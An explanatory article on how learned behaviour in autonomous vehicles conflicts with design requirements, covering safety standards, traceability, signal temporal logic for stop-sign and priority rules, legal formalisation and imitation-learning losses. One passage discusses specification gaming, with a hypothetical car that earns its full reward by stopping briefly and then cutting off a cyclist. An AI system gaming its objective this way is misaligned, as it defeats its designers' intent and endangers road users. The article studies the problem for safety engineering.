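# Conflicts between learned behaviour and design requirements in autonomous vehicles and robots

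## What does it mean for learned behaviour to conflict with a design requirement?

Autonomous vehicles and robots are machines that sense their surroundings, decide what to do and act with little or no human control. Engineers design them to meet requirements, which are statements of what the system must or must not do, such as "Stop at the stop line". Designers, the law or a technical standard set these requirements, and a system's specification is the whole set against which people judge it. In older machines, programmers wrote the rules that carried out the specification, but in newer ones much of the behaviour comes from learned components, which acquire their behaviour by training on data or on a numerical reward. Nobody writes down the rule that a learned component follows, so its behaviour can depart from the specification even when the code contains no mistakes. A specification conflict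 occurs when learned behaviour breaks a requirement, or can meet one requirement only by breaking another.

One design requirement for an autonomous car is that at a stop sign it halts completely before the line, gives way to crossing traffic and only then drives on. Engineers can also write this rule in a formal language for a machine to check. A team could try to get this behaviour from hand-written code, imitation learning or reinforcement learning. Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce recorded human actions, so if the recorded drivers tended to creep over the line, the network will tend to creep too. In reinforcement learning, the network drives by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible. If the reward gives points for progress and penalties for collisions but has no term for stopping, nothing in it favours halting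 at an empty junction.

The network may do a single job, such as recognising the sign. In an end-to-end system, one network turns camera images into a path or into steering and pedal commands. Either way, the team declares an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which it designs the car, such as town streets in daylight below 60 km/h. Even inside that domain, the car can meet distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those in use. For example, a road worker might hold up a stop sign on a pole when every sign in the training recordings stood on a post.

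### From hazard to code

ISO 26262, the international standard that forms the baseline of safety engineering for production road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the steps it prescribes. Engineers first look for hazards, which are events or system states that can lead to a crash, such as following another vehicle too closely. They rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well someone could still control it. This rating sets how rigorous all later work must be, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains. For each hazard, engineers state a safety goal, which they refine into functional requirements, then technical ones, then hardware and software requirements. Programmers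 turn the software requirements into a design and the design into code. Testers then work back up from the code, checking each level against the one that produced it.

The hazard at the stop sign is that the car enters the junction without stopping while someone else has priority, and the safety goal is to prevent that. Near the bottom of the chain, a software requirement might be to command a deceleration of at least *v*²/(2*d*) at speed *v* and distance *d* from the line. At 15 metres per second and 45 metres from the line, the minimum is 2.5 metres per second squared. A programmer can write the function in a few lines, a colleague can check it against the formula, and a tester can run it with different inputs.

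Traceability connects requirements to the code that fulfils them. A trace is an explicit link between two products of the work. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) gives the simple example of a comment that an engineer writes by hand above a function, with the identifier of the requirement that the function fulfils. If nobody can name the requirement behind a piece of code, the code may be superfluous or may add a function that nobody wanted. Someone has probably forgotten to implement a requirement if no code links back to it. Engineers then use the finished links in the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

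### Where the chain breaks

If a trained network replaces the braking function, the code is a long series of multiplications and additions. The same code would run if the network had learned to ignore stop signs, because the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the behaviour. DO-178C, the main software standard in aviation, requires two-way traces between requirements, code and tests. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) concluded in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that a machine-learning model cannot meet its traceability objectives, because in practice nobody can map the values of automatically tuned parameters to particular functions.

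Code coverage is not much more useful for neural networks. Testers measure which parts of a program their tests have exercised, since a part that no test reaches may hide unintended behaviour. In hand-written braking code, this would reveal an untested branch for "sign visible, line not visible". But a network runs nearly the same arithmetic on every input, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one randomly picked input was enough to reach 100% coverage. They do find a narrow route to approval. The trained model counts as its own low-level requirements (those detailed enough to write code from), and DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, the second lowest of its five levels of criticality. However, few people would rate braking at a junction that low.

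Aravantinos and Diehl propose replacing the missing detailed design with the training data set, the network's architecture and the learning configuration, which includes the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and details such as random seeds. The training software needs these to generate the network, just as a programmer needs low-level requirements to write code. They reason that engineers turn to a network when they have failed to break a function down into smaller ones, because if they could write the low-level requirements, they could program the function by hand. To recover some traceability, Aravantinos and Diehl suggest a model of the domain that divides a broad term like "urban" into one-way streets, roundabouts and so on, so that each image in the data set has its own justification. For the stop sign, such a model might list worn signs, signs behind parked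 vans and signs held by road workers. An engineer could then notice that the data contain no signs held by road workers, but still could not tell from the model what the car will do when it meets one.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set contains a finite number that may not represent the rest. Training does not count as verification either, since it fits the model to the data by construction. They also tried to quantify the effect on the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, scoring each method by how strongly the standard recommends it and assessing which ones still apply to learned components.

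| Situation | Verification methods still applicable | Testing methods still applicable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

These shares depend on the two authors' judgement of what applies, but the pattern is still informative. Where a written requirement exists, nearly all the testing can still be done even though nobody can read the network. The losses are mainly in verification by inspection and analysis.

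*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) counters that engineers can still state complete high-level requirements for a learned component and trace them up to hazards. They can also specify what the data must contain and check the data against that specification, using coverage in place of completeness. On this view, traceability breaks only lower down, between the requirement "halt before the line" and the weights.

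Newer standards work around that break but do not close it. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both earlier standards to AI components. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends deriving their requirements from several sources, including the safety requirements allocated to the component, a definition of its input space and shortcomings found in operation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what developers must achieve but not how to verify, quantify and traceably validate it.

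EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes a similar difficulty. It wrote for a September conference of civil aviation directors that the flow-down of requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour, and that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. EASA's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI were still a proposal at that point. Maintenance is also a problem. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, note that established practice is to change safety-critical systems rarely and with clear documentation, whereas developers of learned driving systems retrain them often, and retraining leaves no record of what changed that could support verification.

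### Intended, written and exhibited specifications

The word "specification" can mean what people want, what they wrote or what the machine turns out to do. Safety researchers at DeepMind called these the ideal, design and revealed specifications in a 2018 blog post, *Building safe artificial intelligence*. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain them with the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, which is for the mug to arrive in reasonable time and for nothing to break. The design specification is the proxy the designer builds in, for instance a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness and a wrong final position. The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe once the robot is at work.

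For a learned driver, the requirement in the engineers' documents can differ from the training objective. The requirement is "halt before the line", while the objective may be "match the recorded drivers". DeepMind's "design specification" refers to the objective built into the system, and a requirement can stay in a document for years without being added to that objective. A car that rolls over the line at 5 km/h may therefore break the requirement while fulfilling its training objective almost perfectly.

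A gap between the ideal and design specifications comes from a fault in what people wrote down, while a gap between the design and revealed specifications arises in training or in use. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a well-known result of the first gap, behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Suppose a car is rewarded for reaching zero speed within two metres of the stop line. If it stops there for an instant and then pulls out in front of a cyclist, it earns the full reward but breaks the written requirement, which, unlike the reward, includes giving way.

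Safety engineers already knew of this problem from systems without machine learning. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, a thread on a system safety mailing list, directed colleagues to DeepMind's terms and remarked that the discrepancy is not specific to machine learning, or even to software, and that learning just provides new ways of arriving at it. Another contributor, Matthew Squair, said he thought Nancy Leveson had made the underlying point in her book *Safeware*, that one should judge safety against what is desired because the specification can always be wrong. If that is right, a car may be dangerous even when it meets its requirements, and breaking one may occasionally be sensible.

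### Four kinds of conflict

Conflicts differ in where the fault lies, and so in what somebody would have to repair.

| Kind of conflict | At the stop sign |
|---|---|
| The behaviour breaks a sound requirement | The car rolls over the line while a cyclist has priority. |
| The requirement omits the situation | A police officer waves the car through, and no requirement mentions police officers. |
| Two requirements collide | An ambulance comes up behind, and the car can clear its path only by crossing the line without stopping. |
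| The requirement is disputed | The junction is empty and the view clear, and people disagree about whether a full halt serves any purpose. |

When learned behaviour breaks a sound requirement, the remedy is to change the training or add a safeguard around the network. In *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, Gadd attributes such deviations in learned systems to distribution shift and gaps in the training scenarios. In hand-written systems, he attributes them to an incomplete rulebook, which leads the vehicle into situations that the rule writers did not foresee. A car that combines learned and hand-written parts can have both problems.

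Leaving out a safety requirement can be deadly. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) cite the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber autonomous vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian, as a notable case of failure through missing or misunderstood safety requirements. Such omissions are also hard to avoid. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) observe that people can accept a loosely defined goal, such as driving from York to London, and fill in the details on the way. When a machine does the driving, it has to handle those details, including many that nobody has ever stated.

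The ambulance is a realistic example of requirements that conflict. McDermid and colleagues say that an autonomous car's safety concept would include giving way to emergency services, and they cite a 2023 crash of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco as a sign that this does not always happen. Each requirement is sound by itself, but there is no order of priority between them. When people dispute a requirement, they disagree about the ideal specification, and engineering work on the car will not settle that disagreement.

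The same movement of the car can belong in different rows of the table. Rolling over the line in front of a cyclist breaks a requirement that hardly anyone would question. If the car does the same at three in the morning with nobody in sight, one observer may see a breach and another a badly written rule. A recording of the drive can't settle the disagreement, because it shows how fast the car was going but not whether the requirement should have been obeyed.

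### Conflict and perception error

A car can also run a stop sign because it failed to detect the sign. McDermid and colleagues divide an autonomous system's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensing and understanding produce a world model, the system's internal picture of its surroundings. The researchers use one safety analysis to find errors in the world model that could lead to hazardous decisions, and a separate one to find decisions that would be undesirable even with a perfect world model.

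To test for a conflict, engineers can give the car perfect information about the scene, with the stop sign, the line and the cyclist all in the right places. If the car now stops, the earlier failure was an ordinary perception error, perhaps because a branch hid the sign. If it still rolls through, the learned behaviour itself conflicts with the requirement.

The test works less well on an end-to-end system, which may have no separate world model for an engineer to correct. Terrosi and colleagues, who simulated a car of this type, treat its controller as a black box, so a safety monitor can react to hazardous actions but not to errors in the components. If an engineer cut back the branch and the car then stopped, the engineer still wouldn't know whether the network had missed the half-hidden sign or had detected it and learned that drivers seldom brake for half-hidden signs.

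Unclear definitions also make it harder to tell whether learned behaviour conflicts with a requirement. Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept, and the people who label training images apply their own versions of it. They cite an experiment in which people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. If labellers were unsure whether a stop sign under a road worker's arm counts as a stop sign, a car that drives past it has not clearly made an error or broken a requirement.

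Some requirements apply to perception itself, such as "detect a stop sign from 60 metres in rain". A car that misses the sign violates this requirement, whatever it would have decided afterwards. The standards also do not require perception failures to be separated from decision failures. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) summarises SOTIF as covering limitations in perception, decision-making or specification together. This is reasonable for preventing crashes, which harm people whichever failure causes them. But the difference matters a good deal for repairing the car. More pictures of signs in the rain may fix a network that overlooks them, but they will not help one that has learned to roll through stop signs.

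### What the methods for eliciting requirements lack

Much therefore depends on whether engineers can write good requirements for a learned component. Shahbeigi and Hawkins, at the University of York, surveyed the published methods and found little work that derives these requirements systematically or keeps them traceable to the requirements for the whole system.

They found traceability to be the weakest area, with no concrete and effective solution in the literature. Much of that literature instead uses machine learning to manage requirements. One proposal combines six modelling techniques and links their elements in a matrix, but does not explain why those elements are linked. They also judged that Aravantinos and Diehl's scheme needs more detail before anyone can tell how applicable it is.

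Robustness, the ability to keep performing when conditions vary, has no accepted formal definition in the field, and existing work tends to address one aspect, such as image noise, rather than the wider operating conditions. Data requirements include properties like "sufficient" and "consistent", but the survey found only one framework that offers a benchmark for judging what is sufficient. The usual performance measures are also weak guides. Recall, the share of actual stop signs that a detector finds, does not translate directly into safety, because the few signs it misses may be at the busiest junctions.

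The survey is just as critical of the York group's own guidance. SACE, for whole autonomous systems, and AMLAS, for their learned components, set out what developers should demonstrate, but neither explains in detail how to structure requirements, assess them or show that they trace to the requirements at the level above. Hawkins is the lead author of the publications the survey cites for both, so rivalry is a less likely explanation for the criticism.

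The two authors favour partial specifications, which fix the critical constraints and leave the rest open, with monitoring in operation to cover what they leave out. For traceability, they recommend satisfaction arguments, which are written explanations of why meeting the lower requirements is enough to meet the higher one. For the stop sign, such an argument would have to explain why a certain recall, measured at certain kinds of junction and in certain weather, is good enough for "halt before the line", and why a car that has detected the sign will then brake. The authors consider practical solutions for traceability to be still at an early stage, and the tools they reviewed are not yet widely used in industry.

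## Can a requirement be written so that a machine can check it?

Before a program can check a requirement such as "halt before the line", engineers must define which measured speed counts as a halt and how close to the line the car must be. Choosing these definitions is most of the difficulty. Engineers can then write the requirement as a formula and have a program evaluate it on a recording of any drive, without examining the network that drove the car.

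### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on signals, which are quantities that change over time, such as speed and distance. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition of the language and uses it to plan a car's movements. The smallest unit is a predicate, a condition of the form *p* ≥ 0, where *p* is a number computed from the signals. For example, "The speed *v* is at most 0.1 metres per second" becomes 0.1 − *v* ≥ 0.

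Engineers join predicates with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and then add operators for time. "Always" means a condition holds at every moment, and "eventually" means it holds for at least one moment. "Until" means one condition holds up to a moment when another becomes true. Matching operators for the past include "once", which means a condition held at some earlier moment. Each operator can have a time window, so an engineer can require a car to stop within the next five seconds. Without a window, an operator covers the rest of the recording, or everything before the present moment if it refers to the past.

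Linear temporal logic, an older language, has similar operators but cannot express a duration, as Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) point out in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. It can still express some traffic rules. Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code tells drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap in the traffic. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) expresses this in linear temporal logic as stopping at the junction until there is a safe gap. Adding a three-second wait to that formula would require a workaround.

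Signal temporal logic also gives each recorded run a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the value shows by how much. A program computes the value by starting with the innermost parts of the formula and working outwards.

| Part of the formula | Its robustness value |
|---|---|
| Predicate *p* ≥ 0 | The number *p* at that moment |
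| Not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| Always A | The smallest value of A in the time window |
| Eventually A | The largest value of A in the time window |

The worst moment therefore determines the value of an "always" requirement, and the best moment determines the value of an "eventually" requirement.

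### The stop-sign rule as a number

Suppose the requirement is that the car's speed falls to at most 0.1 m/s before the line. The formula is "eventually 0.1 − *v* ≥ 0", evaluated over the approach to the line. A recording contains five speeds:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed *v* (m/s) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 − *v* | −5.9 | −3.9 | −1.9 | −1.4 | −2.9 |

The largest number in the bottom row is −1.4, so the car violated the requirement. Even at its slowest, it was 1.4 m/s too fast. If it had stopped completely, the largest number would have been 0.1 − 0 = +0.1.

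A numerical score is more useful than true or false when software has to improve the driving. A car that slows to 0.5 m/s scores −0.4, so a planning program can rank this attempt as closer to a stop than the one in the table. Halder and colleagues give this as the reason true-or-false logic is less suited to motion planning.

However, a car that halts in a queue 30 metres before the line and then drives over it at 10 m/s also scores +0.1 under this formula, because its speed reached zero during the approach. To prevent this, engineers can require the car to be slow and within one metre of the line at the same moment. The score at each moment is then the smaller of two numbers, one in metres per second and the other in metres. The sign of the result still indicates whether the car met the requirement, but its size is meaningful only once engineers decide how many metres should count as much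 as one metre per second.

A requirement to wait needs a nested formula. For a three-second halt, an engineer would write "eventually, always for three seconds, 0.1 − *v* ≥ 0". Suppose a car's speeds, recorded once a second, are 3, 0, 0, 0.5 and 2 m/s. The lowest value of 0.1 − *v* is −2.9 in the first complete three-second window and −1.9 in the second, and "eventually" takes the larger, −1.9. The result is negative because the car stopped but moved off too soon. Its size depends on the car's speed at the end of the second window and does not show how many seconds of waiting were missing.

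Halder and colleagues describe a similar weakness using the example of a car that has to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. Two possible paths cross the lane boundary by the same maximum distance, so they have the same standard robustness value for staying in the lane, even though only one returns to it. The researchers therefore add a term for how long the violation lasts, with a weight that somebody has to choose. Other researchers replace the minimum with a kind of average, but this can hide a serious violation. In one example, two requirements with values of −100 and 0.1 average about −50. Halder and colleagues compare eleven such measures, so a robustness value means little unless the engineer also states which measure produced it.

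### From legal text to formula

Somebody has to interpret a legal requirement before a machine can check it. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) divide the work into four steps for German motorways. They extract the rules from statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice, restate each rule precisely in ordinary language, define the predicates and functions it needs, and build the formula. Lawyers can check the ordinary-language version without reading any logic.

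*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) separates codification, which puts a rule into logical form, from concretisation, which gives its predicates a definite meaning. The formula for rule 171 is logically correct, but it includes the symbol "safe gap", and a program can't evaluate it until someone defines a safe gap in seconds or metres.

Maierhofer and colleagues wrote the German stop sign rule in metric temporal logic, a close relative of signal temporal logic, using predicates that are either true or false. The rule applies whenever a car passes the stop line at a stop sign and no working traffic light controls the junction. Before passing the line, the car must have stood still for at least three seconds with the line less than one metre ahead. Standing still means a speed within 0.1 m/s of zero.

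The paper summarises the law on stop signs as requiring only that the driver stop and give way. The three-second wait, the one-metre distance from the line and the 0.1 m/s standstill threshold are user-defined parameters. The earlier motorway paper, which shares two authors with this one, set the standstill threshold at 0.01 m/s, so a car creeping at 0.05 m/s counts as stationary only under the later paper's definition. A careful driver who waits for three seconds 1.5 metres before the line, then drives on when the road is clear, violates the formula.

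The researchers tested the rule on recordings of human drivers at two German junctions, and about 90% of the vehicles complied. The violators mostly rolled through at low speed, or stopped on the line or just past it. But most of the recorded vehicles never passed the stop sign, and an "if... then" formula counts as satisfied when the "if" part never happens. Compliance among drivers who faced the sign must therefore have been lower than 90%. For example, if one vehicle in five had faced it, a 10% violation rate overall would mean that half of those drivers broke the rule.

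Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated more than 2,500 vehicles on the motorway. About 63% kept the formal safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limits as the researchers defined them, and only 37% obeyed every rule tested. Most drivers may break the law within the few seconds of a recording, or the formal rules may be stricter than the law as courts apply it. Both are probably true to some extent. When most ordinary drivers fail a formal rule, engineers should check its thresholds with lawyers before using it to judge a machine.

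### Vague terms

The German researchers explain that traffic rules are usually imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases without complete evidence. An autonomous car records its surroundings, so they consider precise rules reasonable for it, but someone still has to choose the numbers. In *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) ask "how safe is safe?" about the duty to keep a safe distance, and survey attempts to choose such numbers.

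Researchers have set the numerical limits that a machine checks in several ways. One is to follow the courts and established rules of thumb, such as the German advice to keep a distance in metres equal to half the speed in km/h, which is 50 metres at 100 km/h. Another group analysed hundreds of recorded lane changes to find the sideways deviation that typically interferes with other traffic. A third project allowed speeds up to 5% over the limit, to match how the police enforce it.

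Thresholds based on human driving can miss faults that a learned system has copied from human drivers. If most drivers in the data roll through stop signs at 5 km/h, a threshold fitted to them might accept 5 km/h as stopping, and a network trained on the same drivers would then pass the check.

Any sharp threshold also treats very similar actions differently. German motorway rules let drivers pass congested traffic on the right, but only at a slightly higher speed. Maierhofer and colleagues count a lane as congested when at least three vehicles ahead are moving at 10 km/h or less, and they define "slightly higher" as less than about 20 km/h faster. A car passing 19 km/h faster than the congested lane therefore complies, while one passing 21 km/h faster does not. A court could consider visibility and the width of the road, which the formula leaves out.

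Some official guidance is harder still to turn into numbers. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) encoded the Highway Code's rules for junctions in a restricted form of English that software can translate into logic. Rules with a capitalised "MUST" or "MUST NOT" come directly from legislation, and breaking them is an offence. Most of the others use phrases like "should" and "take extra care" to describe a good driver. Sartor and colleagues observe that people know how to handle such terms but autonomous systems may not, so a programmer may need to add common-sense rules that the Code does not state. At a stop sign, taking extra care might mean looking again for motorcycles, and no list of such additions is obviously complete.

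### Exceptions and priority

Engineers can handle exceptions that they know in advance. Esterle and colleagues put them in the "if" part of a rule. The stop sign rule might then read "if there is a stop sign and no police officer is waving the car through, then the car must have stopped". Maierhofer and colleagues did not include signals from police officers, so their formula would record a violation if a car obeyed an officer and drove through without stopping.

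The survey by Manas and colleagues describes a framework with layers of exceptions. The base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception permits it for passing a stalled vehicle "with caution". A program can then report that the car crossed the line and had a recognised reason. But someone still has to define "caution", so the exception makes the rule depend on a vague term again.

Human drivers can also invoke necessity, a legal defence for breaking a rule to prevent greater harm, which covers emergencies that nobody has listed. Halder and colleagues consider listing every combination of conflicting requirements beforehand often intractable, which is one reason why some engineers rank requirements by importance instead. In a simulation by Sartor and colleagues, monitors log possible violations, and separate components called validators decide whether each one deserves a penalty.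 An ambulance that crosses the line without stopping would still appear in the log, but a validator could excuse it.

Priority is difficult to specify for a different reason. It is a relation between road users, and speed and distance alone do not show who must wait. Maierhofer and colleagues derive priority from traffic signs by giving each approach to a junction a number.

| Approach to the junction | Priority value |
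|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1 |
| Give-way sign | 2 |
| No priority sign | 3 |
| Priority road, turning | 4 |
| Priority road, going straight on | 5 |

The vehicle with the higher number has the right of way. If two vehicles have the same number and no traffic light controls the junction, the one coming from the right goes first. The numbers change if extra signs show that the priority road bends, and a separate rule covers left turns across oncoming traffic.

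The car with the lower number may still enter the junction if it does not endanger the other vehicle, so the researchers also had to define "endanger". They say a car endangers another if it enters the area where their paths cross less than half a second after the other has left it, or when the other will reach it within one second. A car also endangers another vehicle that is within 15 metres behind it and braking at 1 m/s² or more. With these thresholds, a program can check a recording for a safe gap, although a court might well choose different ones.

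The researchers left pedestrians, cyclists, buses, rail vehicles and blocked views out of the priority table. Omitting pedestrians and cyclists is a large gap for a junction in a town. Maierhofer and colleagues also mention that in some countries the law does not determine who has the right of way when all vehicles reach an uncontrolled junction at once. People usually resolve this by edging forward or waving. Manas and colleagues warn that an autonomous car that never edges forward at a four-way stop might wait forever, but edging forward too early can be a violation.

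### Predicates and fallible perception

Even a perfect formula depends on the values that people or sensors supply. Sartor and colleagues assume that the sensor readings are correct, and Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the car can see the whole junction clearly. These assumptions are reasonable for studying the logic of traffic rules, but a car on the road cannot rely on them.

Robustness values help determine whether a small measurement error could change the verdict. If the measured speed is never wrong by more than 0.2 m/s, the value for the simple stop-sign formula cannot be wrong by more than 0.2. The result of −1.4 is certainly a violation, since the true value lies between −1.6 and −1.2. A result of +0.1 is less certain, because the true value could be as low as −0.1.

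A missed sign is much worse, because "there is a stop sign here" belongs to the "if" part of the rule. If the car's detector misses the sign, a program using the car's own perception treats the "if" part as false, counts the formula as satisfied, and reports no violation while the car drives through. Manas and colleagues note that even subtle changes to an image can make a network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An independent record, such as a drone video or an accurate map of the signs, would expose the mistake.

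### Deriving requirements from traffic law

Formalising rules by hand is also slow. According to Manas and colleagues, most research covers only a subset of traffic rules, such as those for motorway driving or basic traffic signals, and encoding the full traffic code of even one jurisdiction remains daunting. The code may also change over time, and a car that crosses a border may face different rules. For example, turning right at a red light is legal in most US states but illegal in some countries.

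Large language models, networks trained to process and generate text, could read the laws directly. Manas and colleagues warn that these models may invent rules or misinterpret exceptions. They describe a safer alternative in which legal experts write the rules in restricted English and software translates them into logic in a fixed way.

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* and tried to limit its errors with a fixed catalogue of traffic situations. They built the catalogue from three international standards, and its 227 entries include types of junction, road markings, weather and the movements of other road users. They then split four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, each covering one kind of situation.

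The method has three steps:

1. For each provision and each catalogue entry, the model answers yes or no to whether the provision describes a scenario with that entry. The researchers trained a short numerical prompt for every entry and left the model itself unchanged.
2. When the car meets a situation, software lists the matching entries and retrieves a provision only if all of its entries are on the list.
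3. The model sorts the retrieved provisions into duties and prohibitions, using words such as "should" and "not allowed", and writes out the required behaviour.

On the first step, the method reached an F1 score of 0.804, against 0.513 for the best alternative. F1 combines the share of the model's matches that are correct with the share of correct matches that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. For the written requirements, the researchers reduced 5,897 recorded traffic scenarios to 896 distinct combinations of catalogue entries and wrote reference answers by hand. The F1 scores for matching words were 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, against 0.364 and 0.390 for the best alternatives.

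That is a large improvement, but matching words is a weak test of a legal requirement, because a sentence with "60 km/h" in place of "30 km/h" differs from the correct one by a single word. The output is also text, so someone must still decide what "give way" means in metres and seconds before a program can check a drive against it. Because every entry has to match, a car that fails to notice a work zone will not retrieve the rules that depend on it.

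### The field test on 20 driving systems

Jian and colleagues also built a monitor that checks a moving car against requirements derived from traffic law. They tried it on 20 systems from research institutions at a national autonomous driving competition in China. The cars drove on real roads while software added virtual traffic around them. The monitor sat in the boot and received the paths of the car and the virtual road users. The researchers designed 15 test scenarios, combining road markings with vehicles that appeared on cue, to provoke violations that human drivers often commit.

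More than half of the 20 systems failed to give way properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at junctions without lights and pedestrians on marked crossings. Seventeen (85%) made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings. Some crossed double solid yellow lines or changed lanes over solid white ones, and others kept driving astride a dashed line.

The paper states that experts verified all the monitoring results and found them accurate. It does not say how many experts there were, whether they were independent of the project or what criteria they used. It is also unclear whether they searched the drives for violations the monitor had missed. Without that search, they could confirm that the reported violations were real but not that the monitor had found them all.

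The percentages are shares of systems, so one that crossed a solid line once counts the same as one that did so in every scenario. They also come from situations chosen to cause trouble, so they do not show how often these cars would break the law on an ordinary journey. Research teams built the systems for a competition, where finishing the course may have mattered more than it would for a commercial robotaxi. The results are therefore weak evidence about the robotaxis already carrying passengers.

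The other road users were virtual, so cameras could not see them and the cars presumably received them as injected data. If so, the test came close to giving the cars perfect information about the scene, and ordinary detection errors are a less likely cause of the failures to give way. But a system may also mishandle injected data in ways that would never occur with a real pedestrian. The lane markings were real, so some of the cars that crossed them may have failed to detect them.

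Jian and colleagues suggest that many of the systems represent road users mainly as physical objects, such as boxes with a position and a size, and don't record who has legal priority. Such a system could avoid hitting an ambulance but still fail to let it pass. This explanation fits the failures to give way, but the researchers inferred it from the driving and do not report examining the cars' software. A system might instead represent priority correctly but misjudge the gap, or favour progress over waiting. To tell these causes apart, a team could add explicit priority labels to one system's input, retrain it and rerun the same scenarios.

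## Why does a system trained on human driving break rules it was meant to follow?

A network trained by imitation tends to copy drivers' violations along with their skill, unless engineers remove the violations from the recordings or add another signal about the rules. Exactly what it copies depends on the loss function.

### How imitation learning works

Engineers begin with recordings of someone driving and cut them into samples. Each sample pairs what the sensors registered at one moment, such as a camera image and the car's speed, with what the driver did at that moment, such as a throttle and a steering setting. Training then repeats a short cycle:

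1. The software feeds the sensor data from a sample to the network, which returns a predicted action.
2. A loss function turns the difference between the prediction and the driver's action into a number.
3. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would alter this number, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

The cycle runs through all the samples, usually several times over, and engineers then measure the loss on recordings that they kept out of training. A common choice of loss is the mean squared error, which Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, use for throttle and steering:

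*L* = (1/*T*) Σ |*â*ₜ − *a*ₜ|²

Here, *T* is the number of samples, *a*ₜ is the driver's action in sample *t*, and *â*ₜ is the network's prediction. If the driver set the throttle to 0.5 and the steering to 0, and the network predicts 0.3 and 0.1, the squared error for that sample is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05.

The squared-error formula has no term for stop lines or pedestrians, so a throttle error of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the sum whether the car is on an empty motorway or in front of a child on a crossing.

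### Averaging over drivers at a stop sign

Suppose that 0.5% of recorded drivers stop fully at a stop sign and the rest cross the line at 2 m/s. These speeds are only illustrative. Suppose also that the sensor data look the same every time, so the network has to give one prediction, *c*, for all the drivers. Its average squared error is then

0.005*c*² + 0.995(*c* − 2)²

The average squared error is smallest where its slope, 2*c* − 3.98, equals zero, which gives *c* = 1.99 m/s. This is the drivers' average speed, because the average always minimises squared error. The average error there is 0.0199, while predicting a full stop would give an error of 3.98, 200 times as large. Training therefore pushes the network away from the legal behaviour. Under the simple stop-sign formula, which allows at most 0.1 m/s, the trained car would have a robustness value of −1.89.

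A network that averages the behaviour of human drivers can break a rule that most of them obey. If 60% of drivers stopped at a stop line and 40% rolled through at 2 m/s, the network would predict 0.8 m/s, a speed at which no driver in the data crossed the line.

If engineers replace the squared error with the absolute error, the best prediction is the median driver, who rolls at 2 m/s in the first example and stops in the second. They can also train a network to output a probability for each possible action, using a log-likelihood loss, which is lowest when the probabilities match how often drivers took each action. Such a network assigns 0.5% to stopping and 99.5% to rolling. A car that picks actions at random with these probabilities stops about once in 200 approaches, and one that always takes the most probable action never stops. When nearly all the recorded drivers roll through, none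 of these losses produces a car that reliably stops.

Recorded approaches to a junction differ, and the network can learn from the differences. If drivers usually stop when a cyclist is crossing, it can learn to stop for cyclists and roll through only when the junction is empty. But a driver may have stopped because of a siren, and if the recordings have no sound, the network can only average that driver's behaviour with that of the others.

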